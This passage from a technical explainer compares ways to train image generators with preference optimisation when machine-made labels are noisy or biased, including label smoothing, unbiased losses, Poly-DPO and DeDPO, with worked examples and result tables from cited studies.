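The limit also preserves the effect of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A hard label treats A as certain to win, which in the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite lead in reward, enough to outweigh a penalty of any strength. So with hard labels, the generator stays close to the reference model only because training is short and its ability to fit every pair is limited.

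A label of 0.8 can mean that 80% of people prefer A, or that everyone prefers A but the labeller gets a fifth of such pairs wrong. A margin of 1.39 is correct in the first case and too small in the second. The two standard corrections for labelling errors differ on this point.

### Two corrections for a known error rate

Suppose a single judge labels every pair and is wrong at random on a fraction e of them. Qwen2.5-VL matched the human labels on about 83% of Pham and colleagues' Pick-a-Pic pairs, so e would be about 0.17 if the model were wrong in every mismatch.

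Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a soft label of 1 − e. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this use of it to Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. The loss is

L_smooth = (1 − e) · L(given) + e · L(reversed)

where L(given) is the ordinary loss with the recorded label and L(reversed) is the loss with winner and loser swapped. For e = 0.17, each pair has a target margin of log(0.83 / 0.17) = 1.59 in favour of its recorded winner.

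However, a generator learns from many similar pairs, and their labels partly average out. Suppose A is always better in a group of pairs, but only 83% of the labels name A. Even without smoothing, these errors limit the group's target margin to 1.59. Smoothing lowers the average label again, to 0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.72, which reduces the target margin to 0.93.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss works in the opposite direction. It gives the recorded label a weight u and the reversed label a weight v, chosen so that labelling errors cancel on average. Let C be the ordinary loss with the correct label and W the loss with the wrong one. The judge is right with probability 1 − e, which gives uC + vW, and wrong with probability e, which gives uW + vC. The average is

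[ (1 − e)u + ev ] · C + [ eu + (1 − e)v ] · W

This equals C, the loss with clean labels, if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives

u = (1 − e) / (1 − 2e) and v = −e / (1 − 2e)

For e = 0.17, the weights are 1.26 and −0.26. At a margin of 1 in favour of the better image, C is 0.31 and W is 1.31. The corrected loss is then 0.06 for a correct label and 1.57 for a wrong one. Weighted by the probabilities of the two cases, 0.83 and 0.17, the average corrected loss is 0.31, equal to C.

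The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards the recorded winner in this example. With clean labels, the push would be 0.27.

| Loss | Correct label | Wrong label | Average push towards the better image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing | 0.10 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Unbiased loss | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Smoothing weakens every label, whether correct or wrong, while the unbiased loss strengthens every label and relies on the correct ones outnumbering the wrong ones.

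The unbiased loss makes training less steady. The pushes from a correct and a wrong label differ by 1 / (1 − 2e), so their variance is e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)². That is 0.32 for e = 0.17, 6 for e = 0.4 and about 25 for e = 0.45. At e = 0.5 the labels contain no information and the weights become infinite. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show, for a simplified class of models, that training with the unbiased loss needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as training on clean labels. That is 2.3 times as many at e = 0.17 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

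The correction is also unbiased only on average over many possible sets of errors, but each pair in a real dataset has one fixed label. It adds a constant push of e / (1 − 2e) towards the recorded winner, however large the margin already is. A generator trained on the same wrong label often enough to memorise the pair will therefore keep moving in the wrong direction.

### How well the corrections work on language models

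Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. On a scale where 1 is best, its reviews scored 0.99 with the unbiased loss, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Plain DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99.

Smoothing helped little in two later studies, but their results differ on how much the unbiased loss helps. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on dialogues. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a set of answers to general instructions. Both studies flipped some labels at random and used a GPT model to judge the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, but the opponents differed between the two studies.

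| Loss | Llama, 20% flipped | Llama, 40% flipped | Mistral, 20% flipped | Mistral, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 80.4 | 69.8 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Label smoothing | 80.2 | 70.9 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| Unbiased loss | 89.3 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 83.2 |

Wang and colleagues propose another correction, which applies the known error rate to the generator's prediction instead of to the label. If the generator gives the recorded winner a probability G, the label should name that image with probability (1 − e)G + e(1 − G). Their loss is equivalent to

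L = −log[ (1 − e)G + e(1 − G) ]

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered this formula and rejected it because its average differs from the clean loss. Wang and colleagues prove that it nevertheless reaches its minimum at the correct point. Its practical advantage over the unbiased loss is that it reduces the effect of labels that strongly conflict with the generator's margin. If the margin is −3 and e is 0.17, the push towards the recorded winner is 0.15, compared with 0.95 for plain DPO. On the dialogue test with 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.2-3B won 85.6% of comparisons.

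Wang and colleagues also prove that a developer can safely overestimate e with this loss, but they assume that one of the two answers is always the preferred one, and people often disagree about images. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, the labels record their choices without error, and the developer sets e to 0.17. The loss is then lowest when the generator gives A a probability of (0.70 − 0.17) / 0.66 = 0.80. If e is set to 0.3 or more, that probability rises to 1, and the generator no longer reflects the minority's taste.

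### Weighting by the size of the preference

RankDPO, the loss that Karthik and colleagues designed for Syn-Pic, keeps hard labels but gives more weight to pairs that are far apart in the ranking of four images. An image with score φ has a gain of 2^φ − 1, and an image in place k has a discount of log(1 + k). The weight of a pair is

(difference in gain) × (difference in 1 / discount)

For scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the gains are 0.74, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07. With base-2 logarithms, the values of 1 / discount are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. Using another base would multiply all the weights by the same number.

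| Pair of places | Difference in gain | Difference in 1 / discount | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.083 | 11% |
| 1st and 3rd | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.163 | 22% |
| 1st and 4th | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.381 | 51% |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 2% |
| 2nd and 4th | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.089 | 12% |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.024 | 3% |

The pair of the best and worst images carries half of the total weight, and the three pairs that include the best image together carry 83%. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to generate more images like the best one.

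But the weights don't measure how reliable the labels are. These are the rounded scores from the earlier example of Syn-Pic's ranking, in which all five reward models agreed on only one pair, preferring the third image to the fourth. That pair gets 3% of the weight here, while the pair of best and worst images, on which the models split 4–1, gets 51%. Weighting also doesn't limit the margin, because it multiplies the slope of the hard-label loss, and that slope never reaches zero.

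Karthik and colleagues compared several ways to train SDXL on Syn-Pic. Two of these methods don't use comparisons between images. One trains only on winning images, and the other trains on all images with weights based on their HPSv2.1 scores.

| Training | DSG score | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning images only | 76.56 | 85.45 | 0.78 |
| All images, weighted by score | 77.02 | 85.55 | 0.79 |
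| Plain Diffusion-DPO | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| Diffusion-DPO with gain weights | 79.15 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
| Full RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

The full method raises the DSG score by 0.42 points over plain Diffusion-DPO, less than half the increase from random labels in the same team's tests. It raises VQAScore by 1.25 points, and nearly all of that increase comes from the gain weights. VQAScore also helped produce the scores behind those weights, so this increase is weaker evidence.

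### Weighting by the generator's own confidence

Poly-DPO takes its weights from the generator instead of the judges. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, add one term to the Diffusion-DPO loss:

L = −log G + α(1 − G)

G is again the probability the generator assigns to the recorded winner. The push towards that winner now has size (1 − G)(1 + αG) instead of 1 − G.

| Generator's probability for the recorded winner | Push with α = 0 | Push with α = 8 |
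|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The pushes are best compared within each column, because a developer can rescale them all with the learning rate. In plain Diffusion-DPO, a label that strongly contradicts the generator's preference has nearly twice the effect of a label on a pair where the generator favours neither image. With α = 8, it has about half the effect. The smaller effect helps if such labels are mostly wrong, but it also slows correction when the generator's strong preferences are wrong.

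Liang and colleagues had already used the same loss, apart from a constant factor, for language models, and they explain why the extra term tolerates random errors. If a share q of the labels on similar pairs favour A, the average of the term is q(1 − G) + (1 − q)G, where G is now the probability of A. This is linear in G, so it is lowest at G = 1 whenever q is above one half. Random errors at a rate below one half move q closer to one half but never past it, so the minimum stays at G = 1.

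For the same reason, the extra term alone treats a 55% majority like a unanimous one. Liang and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO loss in the total partly because it leaves room for minority preferences. In their tests of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the combined loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3% when they had flipped 40% of the labels, but lowered it from 90.6% to 89.2% when they had flipped none.

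For image generators, Li and colleagues got the best results on Pick-a-Pic v2 with α = 8. The table compares their GenEval scores with those of Semi-DPO, the filtering and relabelling method from the previous section.

| Training on Pick-a-Pic v2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Semi-DPO | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| Poly-DPO | 49.9 | 60.3 |

Poly-DPO has the highest score for both generators, although it needs no other reward models and no relabelling. Its biggest gain on SDXL was in giving each of several objects its own colour, from 18.5 to 31.0, while counting fell slightly, from 49.1 to 46.3. Semi-DPO scores higher on ImageReward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.816 against 0.716), but its filter included ImageReward. Li and colleagues chose α using prompts from some of the same test sets on which they report reward-model scores, so the GenEval results are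 more convincing.

### Why cleaner data may not need the extra term

Li and colleagues also built a dataset, ViPO-Image-1M. It contains one million image pairs at 1024 by 1024 pixels, made by recent generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX. VLMs filtered and labelled the pairs in five equal groups: aesthetics, match to the prompt, rendered text, portraits and composition. Each group has its own criterion, which avoids some of the conflicts that arise when a single label covers every quality.

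On this dataset, the best α was close to zero, the value at which Poly-DPO becomes Diffusion-DPO, and results changed little when α varied around zero. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that good data make the extra term unnecessary. However, this experiment differed from the one on Pick-a-Pic v2 in more than the labels. The images were newer and larger, and Li and colleagues had first trained the generator to reproduce the winning images.

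The labels also still contained errors. In a check with 18 people and 40 image pairs from each group, the VLM matched the majority choice 84.0% of the time, while the average person matched it 74.9% of the time. The VLM's 16% disagreement rate is about the same as the 17% in the worked example, yet no correction helped. The need for Poly-DPO's extra term may therefore depend less on the error rate than on how often the labels conflict. A judge with a steady bias produces labels that rarely conflict, so an α near zero doesn't show that the labels are right.

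Training on ViPO improved recent generators. Li and colleagues measured them after each of two training stages, the first on the winning images and the second on the preference pairs. DPG-Bench measures how well images follow long prompts, and the last column gives the share of words the generator rendered correctly.

| Generator and training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
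| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.69 | 84.2 | 0.44 |
| After winning images | 0.80 | 84.2 | 0.59 |
| After preference pairs | 0.83 | 87.7 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.69 | 83.8 | 0.49 |
| After winning images | 0.75 | 83.6 | 0.21 |
| After preference pairs | 0.79 | 87.3 | 0.69 |

Training on the winning images accounts for most of the gain on GenEval, but only the preference stage improved DPG-Bench. It also reversed FLUX's sharp drop in text rendering. Machine labels from a good VLM can therefore bring improvements that copying good images does not, even with an ordinary loss function.

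### When errors depend on what the images show

Label smoothing and the unbiased loss assume that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. An ensemble's errors probably don't fit this assumption, because they cluster on particular kinds of image.

Suppose a judge is biased towards glossy pictures. On three-quarters of the pairs, the glossier image is also the better one, and the judge is right 97% of the time. On the other quarter, it is right only 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 83%, so a developer would set e to 0.17. The table gives the margin at which each loss settles on the pairs where gloss and quality conflict.

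| Loss | Average label for the better image | Margin for the better image |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Label smoothing | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| Unbiased loss | 0.35 | −0.63 |

A model trained with any of the three losses ranks the worse image first. Smoothing makes the model less confident in this mistake, while the unbiased loss makes it more confident by amplifying whichever label is more common. Wang and colleagues' correction has the same weakness. They extend their proof to error rates that vary between pairs, but only if every rate is below one half, and here the rate on conflicting pairs is 60%.

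Experiments with language models show both effects. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on data in which 30% of the labels favoured much longer answers. The model's answers averaged 407 tokens (pieces of words) with plain DPO, 366 with label smoothing and 450 with the unbiased loss. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the unbiased loss still had by far the best win rate, 57% against 36% for plain DPO. A developer who looked only at the win rate would not notice that the correction had made the length bias worse.

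Afzali and colleagues propose a way to correct biases that a developer can name in advance. They collect a small dataset rich in the bias and train the model to show it whenever a special marker appears in the prompt. The main training then moves the model away from the behaviour the marker produces. Answers averaged 363 tokens, and the win rate was 49%.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the same loss formula as Wang and colleagues but estimate a separate error rate, e, for each pair. In their method, FA-DPO, a small model predicts e from features such as the length of the two answers and the language model's own margin. If the predicted rate is above one half, training reverses the label. They tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B, a small language model. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that the model ranked correctly after training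 on labels they had flipped according to the content of the answers.

| Loss | 10% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 51.9 |
| Label smoothing | 62.6 | 53.9 |
| Unbiased loss | 65.9 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 67.2 | 70.8 |

The unbiased loss helped when errors were rare, but at a 40% error rate it left the model slightly worse than chance. The methods differed less in their written answers. At the same error rate, FA-DPO won 69.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and plain DPO won 64.4%.

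FA-DPO probably did better in this test than it would on real image labels, because the simulated errors depended on the kind of features it uses to predict them. With real labels, a developer would have to guess which features affect the errors, such as gloss, style or the number of objects.

FA-DPO also needs a model that is already mostly right. Xu and colleagues prove that its error estimates converge if the language model's predictions are accurate. When they skipped the initial training of the error predictor, accuracy on another dataset fell from 97–99% to 77–85%. If the generator has already learned the labellers' bias, the error predictor has little basis for detecting it.

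Training can also use several reward models without first turning their scores into labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that trains a language model to reproduce the preferences of a family of reward models, with a cautious version for when the reward models may be wrong. The method performed similarly to plain DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

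### Turning vote shares into probabilities

A single error rate also fits poorly when some labels come from a unanimous panel and others from a narrow majority. *RE-PO* similarly argues against treating all human labels as equally reliable, since annotators differ in expertise and effort. Soft labels can reflect these differences, but raw vote shares may reflect them poorly. The table compares the target margins for the earlier example of five judges who gave a shared verdict on half of the pairs.

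| Vote | Vote share | Target margin from vote share | Measured accuracy | Target margin from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| 5–0 | 1.00 | No limit | 0.74 | 1.06 |

Raw vote shares give the most influence to the unanimous labels, which are much less accurate than the 4–1 labels. Applying label smoothing to the majority labels with a single error rate wouldn't fix this, because it would give all three groups the same target.

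A developer can calibrate the labels by collecting human choices on a random sample of pairs from each group and using the measured agreement rate as the soft label. With 100 choices per group, a measured rate of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight points, so the right target margin could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.0. A panel of five has three groups, so this takes 300 choices, or $15 at five cents each.

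If each choice comes from a different person, the measured rate is the probability that a randomly chosen person agrees with the panel. That rate already reflects both the panel's errors and differences in taste, so the developer should not also apply label smoothing or the unbiased loss.

Calibrating by vote alone still averages accuracy across different kinds of image. Suppose 4–1 votes are right 95% of the time on photographs and 60% on logos. If the sample is mostly photographs, the soft label will be close to 0.95, which is far too high for logos. The developer would need a separate sample of logos to detect the error.

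## How can a small set of human labels correct the ensemble's bias?

Comparing human labels with the judges' labels on a random sample of pairs can reveal a bias that all the judges share. Pham and colleagues build this comparison into the training loss in a method called Debiased DPO (DeDPO), which trains on pseudo-labels for every pair and adds a correction measured on the pairs that people have also labelled. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on how to combine the two kinds of label for images, although each run used a single judge.

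### The corrected loss

Suppose people label 1,250 pairs drawn at random from a pool of 5,000, and the judge labels all 5,000, including those 1,250. The DeDPO loss is

L = J_all + H − J_sample

J_all is the average Diffusion-DPO loss over all 5,000 pairs with the judge's labels. H is the average over the 1,250 sampled pairs with the human labels, and J_sample is the average over the same pairs with the judge's labels. The difference H − J_sample measures how much the loss on the sampled pairs changes when human labels replace the judge's. Adding it to J_all applies that change to the whole pool.

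The loss is unbiased, meaning its average over random samples equals the loss with a human label on every pair. Let J be the expected loss of a random pair with the judge's label, and T the expected loss with a human label.

1. The expected value of J_all is J.
2. The sample is random, so the expected value of H is T and that of J_sample is J.
3. The expected value of L is therefore J + T − J = T.

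The proof doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so a poor judge makes the corrected loss noisier but doesn't bias it. Naive mixing instead adds the average human-label loss to the average pseudo-label loss on the remaining pairs, so its expected value is T + J. The judge's bias stays in that loss however many pairs the developer adds.

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposed this loss for classifying images and detecting objects. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is correct if either the judge's predictions or the assumed probability that a pair gets a human label is correct. A developer who chooses pairs for labelling at random knows that probability exactly.

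### The target for a single pair

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the three terms reduce to one target per pair. If only the judge has labelled a pair, the target is the pseudo-label ẑ. If a person has also given it the label z, the target is

ẑ + (n / h) · (z − ẑ)

where n is the number of pairs in the pool and h the number with human labels. In the example, n / h is 4. If the human label is 1 and the pseudo-label is 0.3, the target is 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1. This isn't a probability, but the loss can still use it. Each human-labelled pair represents itself and three pairs that no person has seen, on which the judge probably makes similar errors.

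In practice, Pham and colleagues fill half of every training batch with human-labelled pairs so that each update includes the correction. Because those pairs then appear more often, the factor drops from 4 to 2, and the target in the example becomes 1.7.

Unlike label smoothing and the unbiased loss, DeDPO can correct the judge from the previous section, which is right on only 40% of the pairs in which gloss and quality conflict. The developer doesn't have to know that the bias concerns gloss. On these pairs, the average target for the better image is 0.4 where the labels come from the machine and 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.8 where they come from humans. The average over all of them is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 1, as it would be with perfect labels.

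This averaging works only while the generator treats the pairs as similar. If it trains long enough to memorise individual pairs, it can learn the wrong order for machine-labelled pairs. It will also keep raising the margin on corrected pairs, because with a target of 3.1 the slope of the loss is always at least 2.1 in magnitude. Zhu and colleagues found that training directly on the corrected loss could be unstable, so they phased in the correction.

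### What the convergence theorem requires

Pham and colleagues also prove how quickly the generator's margins f approach f*, the best margins that this type of generator could learn from human labels on every possible pair:

average of (f − f*)² ≤ C · K / n + c · (judge's error)² · (error in the labelling probabilities)²

K depends on the complexity of the functions the generator can represent, and it grows slowly with n. If people label a random sample, the developer knows the labelling probabilities, so the second term is zero however bad the judge is. The judge must also be independent of the labels used in training.

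For a fixed C, the first term shrinks as the total number of pairs grows. But C rises as the human share falls, growing with roughly the square of n / h in the proof, so adding machine labels to a fixed human set weakens the guarantee. With 1,250 human labels, (n / h)² / n is 0.0032 for a pool of 5,000 pairs and 0.064 for a pool of 100,000. K is also likely to be enormous for a network with hundreds of millions of weights, so the theorem can't predict the error of a real generator.

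The earlier result from Zhu and colleagues is easier to interpret. They measure how far the best solution is from being a minimum of the corrected loss. This error falls with the square root of the total number of examples if the judge is perfect, but if the judge is imperfect, the guarantee depends only on the number of human-labelled examples.

### Results on image generators

For the main experiments, Pham and colleagues trained on the PickScore-sorted subsets of Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPDv2 described earlier, each with 5,000 pairs. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL label the rest. They then scored images for 1,632 new prompts.

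| Training pairs and generator | Score | 1,250 human labels only | Naive mixing | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| | HPSv3 | 4.99 | 5.07 | 5.19 | 5.15 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | PickScore | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| | HPSv3 | 6.53 | 6.71 | 6.99 | 7.01 |
| HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
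| | HPSv3 | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | PickScore | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |
| | HPSv3 | 6.28 | 6.38 | 6.46 | 6.49 |

On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO clearly beats naive mixing and about matches training on four times as many human labels. The gains on HPDv2 are much smaller because Qwen2.5-VL's labels match human labels more often there (93%, against 83% on Pick-a-Pic), which leaves less bias to correct.

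It is hard to tell how much of this is chance. The reported standard deviations over 15 seeds are small, between 0.011 and 0.017 for PickScore. But the paper gives 20 standard deviations for each of the two training sets, and 19 of the 20 match between the sets to the last digit, which is very unlikely for separate measurements. Another experiment suggests more variation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with DeDPO on 2,500 human and 2,500 machine labels had a PickScore of 21.85, slightly lower than the 21.91 it reached with half as many human labels.

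About 20 raters also compared roughly 800 pairs of images for each match-up, without knowing which version had made which image. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first version, leaving out ties, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Visual quality | General preference | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDPO against naive mixing | 57.3 (53.7 to 60.8) | 54.1 (50.4 to 57.7) | 53.4 (49.0 to 57.8) |
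| 5,000 human labels against DeDPO | 53.7 (49.4 to 57.8) | 54.0 (50.1 to 57.9) | 51.0 (44.3 to 57.5) |

Raters preferred DeDPO to naive mixing, but slightly preferred full human labelling to DeDPO. They didn't compare DeDPO with the version trained on only the 1,250 human labels, so the study can't show whether people see any benefit from adding the machine labels.

Labelling 1,250 pairs instead of 5,000 saves only $187.50 at five cents a comparison. The saving matters more for larger pools, or for images that only specialists can judge.

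### Unsorted pairs and larger pools

Sorting by PickScore makes the judge's task easier, so Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic v2. They also included PixArt-Σ, a generator with a different type of network. The ImageReward columns give the percentage of prompts on which each version scored highest of the four.

| Labels | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | PixArt-Σ, PickScore | PixArt-Σ, ImageReward |
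|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels only | 21.67 | 19.1 | 22.34 | 19.0 |
| Naive mixing | 21.69 | 23.1 | 22.57 | 22.2 |
| DeDPO | 21.75 | 28.7 | 22.58 | 28.7 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.75 | 29.1 | 22.67 | 30.1 |

DeDPO still does better than naive mixing, but for PixArt-Σ the PickScore gain is only 0.01. The ImageReward gains are larger and do not involve PickScore.

In another test, the team kept the same 1,250 human labels and enlarged the machine-labelled pool to 98,800 pairs. The naively mixed version's PickScore peaked at 8,800 machine-labelled pairs and then fell. DeDPO's PickScore improved slightly up to 38,800 pairs and fell less after that. Each enlargement added pairs from further down the PickScore ranking, so pool size and pair quality changed together. Even full human labelling gave worse results as these pairs were added.

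That test also broke the condition that people label a random sample. All the human labels came from the top 5,000 pairs, while most of the larger pool ranked below them. The correction therefore measured the judge's errors on relatively clear pairs and applied them to more ambiguous ones. A developer who enlarges a pool should have people label some of the added pairs.

### How much do the pseudo-labels contribute?

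Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-VL with other judges, including CLIP, whose labels matched the human ones on only 50% of pairs. DeDPO's results with CLIP were close to those with Qwen2.5-VL. They take this as a sign that the method depends less on the judge's quality. But if a judge at chance level is almost as useful as one that is right 83% of the time, the gain may not come from the information in the pseudo-labels.

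To see what one should expect, it helps to rewrite the loss as

L = H + λ ( J_rest − J_sample )

where J_rest is the average pseudo-label loss on the pairs without human labels. The original DeDPO loss has λ = 0.75 for this pool, and the balanced batches lower it to 0.5. *PPI++* (2023), which develops the same kind of correction for general statistics, shows that the loss is unbiased for any fixed λ. It also gives a way to choose λ from the data, so that a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In DeDPO, the make-up of the batches fixes λ in advance.

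To see why the weight λ matters, suppose a developer wants to know how often people choose the glossier of two images, and that people and the judge each choose it about half the time. If the judge agrees with people on a share a of pairs, their choices have a correlation of 2a − 1. With 1,250 human labels, 3,750 machine labels and λ = 0.5, the variance of the corrected estimate is 4/3 − (2a − 1) times the variance from using the human labels alone.

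| Judge | Agreement with people | Relative variance | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP or coin tosses | 50% | 1.33 | 940 |
| One judge from the earlier example | 70% | 0.93 | 1,340 |
| Five such judges with shared errors | 76.8% | 0.80 | 1,570 |
| Qwen2.5-VL on sorted Pick-a-Pic pairs | 83% | 0.67 | 1,860 |
| Qwen2.5-VL on sorted HPDv2 pairs | 93% | 0.47 | 2,640 |

If agreement is below about 67%, the machine labels make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when λ is estimated from the human labels. For normally distributed data with h human labels, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(h − 2), which is 0.03 for 1,250 labels and 0.10 for 100. A tuned weight would therefore do very little harm here and would protect against a bad judge.

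Training a generator is more complicated than estimating one average, but random labels still had the predicted effect. When Pham and colleagues flipped half of the pseudo-labels at random, DeDPO scored 21.65 on PickScore, compared with 21.56 for naive mixing and 21.76 for human labels alone. CLIP's labels agreed with people no more often than these random labels did, but gave a much better result.

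One possible explanation for the gap is that CLIP is often right about content and often wrong about looks. That would make the generator's training less noisy for content but noisier for looks, so it wouldn't obviously raise PickScore. Another is that the loss puts more emphasis on human labels that contradict the judge. With hard labels and balanced batches, their target is 2 instead of 1, and with CLIP about half of the human-labelled pairs have this higher target. The gap could also be partly due to chance.

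According to the published code, naive mixing gives J_rest a weight of 1. DeDPO lowers this weight to 0.5 and also subtracts half of J_sample. The paper's baselines don't include a control run that only lowers the weight, so they don't show how much the subtraction adds.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from language models that how labels are weighted matters. One of its methods corrects a judge's bias while the model generates new text. For summaries, this correction raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8%, and adding extra weight on the trusted labels then raised it to 75.8%. But the extra weight also halved the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, which may explain some of the second gain.

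Xia and colleagues also tested an offline method much like DeDPO. Their judge favoured long summaries and agreed with the trusted labels only 63.1% of the time. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied those labels in place of people and also evaluated the results. The table shows how often the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries.

| Share of pairs with trusted labels | Naive mixing | Corrected loss |
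|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| All | 81.6% | – |

The correction helped at every share. A second judge, not used in training, also preferred it each time, though by only 0.4 points at 5%. The study has no run on the trusted labels alone, so, like the human comparison of DeDPO, it doesn't show how the corrected method compares with using only those labels.

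Zhu and colleagues included a run with human labels alone when they trained a detector to find objects in driving scenes. With 1/24 of the labels, the detector's average precision was 7.6 for human labels alone, 7.6 for naive mixing and 8.2 for the corrected loss. With a quarter of the labels, it was 25.7, 28.4 and 27.5. Machine labels clearly helped in the second case, but naive mixing did slightly better than the corrected loss.

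### Using the same labels to judge and to correct

The proof doesn't hold if the judge was trained on the human labels used for the correction. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of the pairs it was trained on and 80% of new ones. If a developer uses the training pairs for the correction, the judge appears to be wrong on 5% of pairs, but it is wrong on 20% of the rest of the pool. The correction then removes only about a quarter of the errors.

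Pham and colleagues saw a small correction of this kind when the generator labelled its own pairs, as in SAIL. Naive mixing with these labels gave a PickScore of 21.79, the best uncorrected score of any judge, but DeDPO raised it only to 21.84.

The same problem would arise with most popular reward models if the human labels came from the public datasets used to train them. A panel of these models would look more accurate on its training pairs than on new images. A developer can avoid this by collecting new human labels on new images, even if the models were trained on other human labels.

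The new labels lose their independence if the developer also uses them to calibrate or weight the judges. Zhu and colleagues recommend splitting the data in this case. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review of such corrections, lists a related technique, cross-fitting, which uses every label. For an ensemble, it could work like this:

1. Divide the human-labelled pairs at random into halves A and B.
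2. Calibrate the ensemble on A and use its pseudo-labels to compute the correction on B.
3. Calibrate it on B and compute the correction on A.
4. Average the two losses.

### Replacing the single judge with an ensemble

The DeDPO loss works with any pseudo-label between 0 and 1, so an ensemble's vote share can replace the judge's label. The same proof applies, since it requires only that the ensemble stay fixed and not learn from the sampled labels. However, nobody has tested this on an image generator, and Pham and colleagues used only single judges.

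An ensemble should make the correction less noisy, because the majority usually agrees with people more often than one judge does. In the table of variances above, going from one judge at 70% to five with shared errors makes the data equivalent to 1,570 human labels, up from 1,340. If the five judges' errors were independent, the data would be equivalent to about 1,900. The correction removes the ensemble's shared bias on average, but shared errors still reduce how much the machine labels add.

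The human labels must describe the same kind of pair as the pool. Pick-a-Pic's existing labels may not correct pseudo-labels on a new generator's images, because the judges may make different mistakes on the old images. Xia and colleagues allow for such differences by weighting each human-labelled pair by how much more likely it is to occur in the new pool than in the old one. They estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. In their test on summaries, the weighting raised the win rate only from 74.0% to 74.6%. If the old and new images came from very different generators, the classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and a handful of old pairs would receive nearly all the weight.

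### Cheaper uses of human labels

A developer can also use human labels without changing the loss, most simply to test whether the reward models work. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares four reward models with human ratings from SEA-VL, a collection of images from Southeast Asia. On 500 pairs, the best model gave the higher-rated image the higher score 46.6% of the time. The margin of error is about four points, so this is no better than chance. The pairs were random, so the two images may have shown different subjects, which reward models aren't trained to compare. The team still used one of the four models to select training data, partly because it was fast.

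Human labels can also set the judges' weights. Let d₁ to d₅ be the differences between two images' normalised scores under five judges. The developer fits

P(people prefer A) = sigmoid( w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ )

to a few hundred human choices. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this does not mistake agreement for accuracy. If three judges are near-copies, they share the weight that one of them would have received. The gain may be small, as it was when Kohli weighted language-model judges by their measured accuracy.

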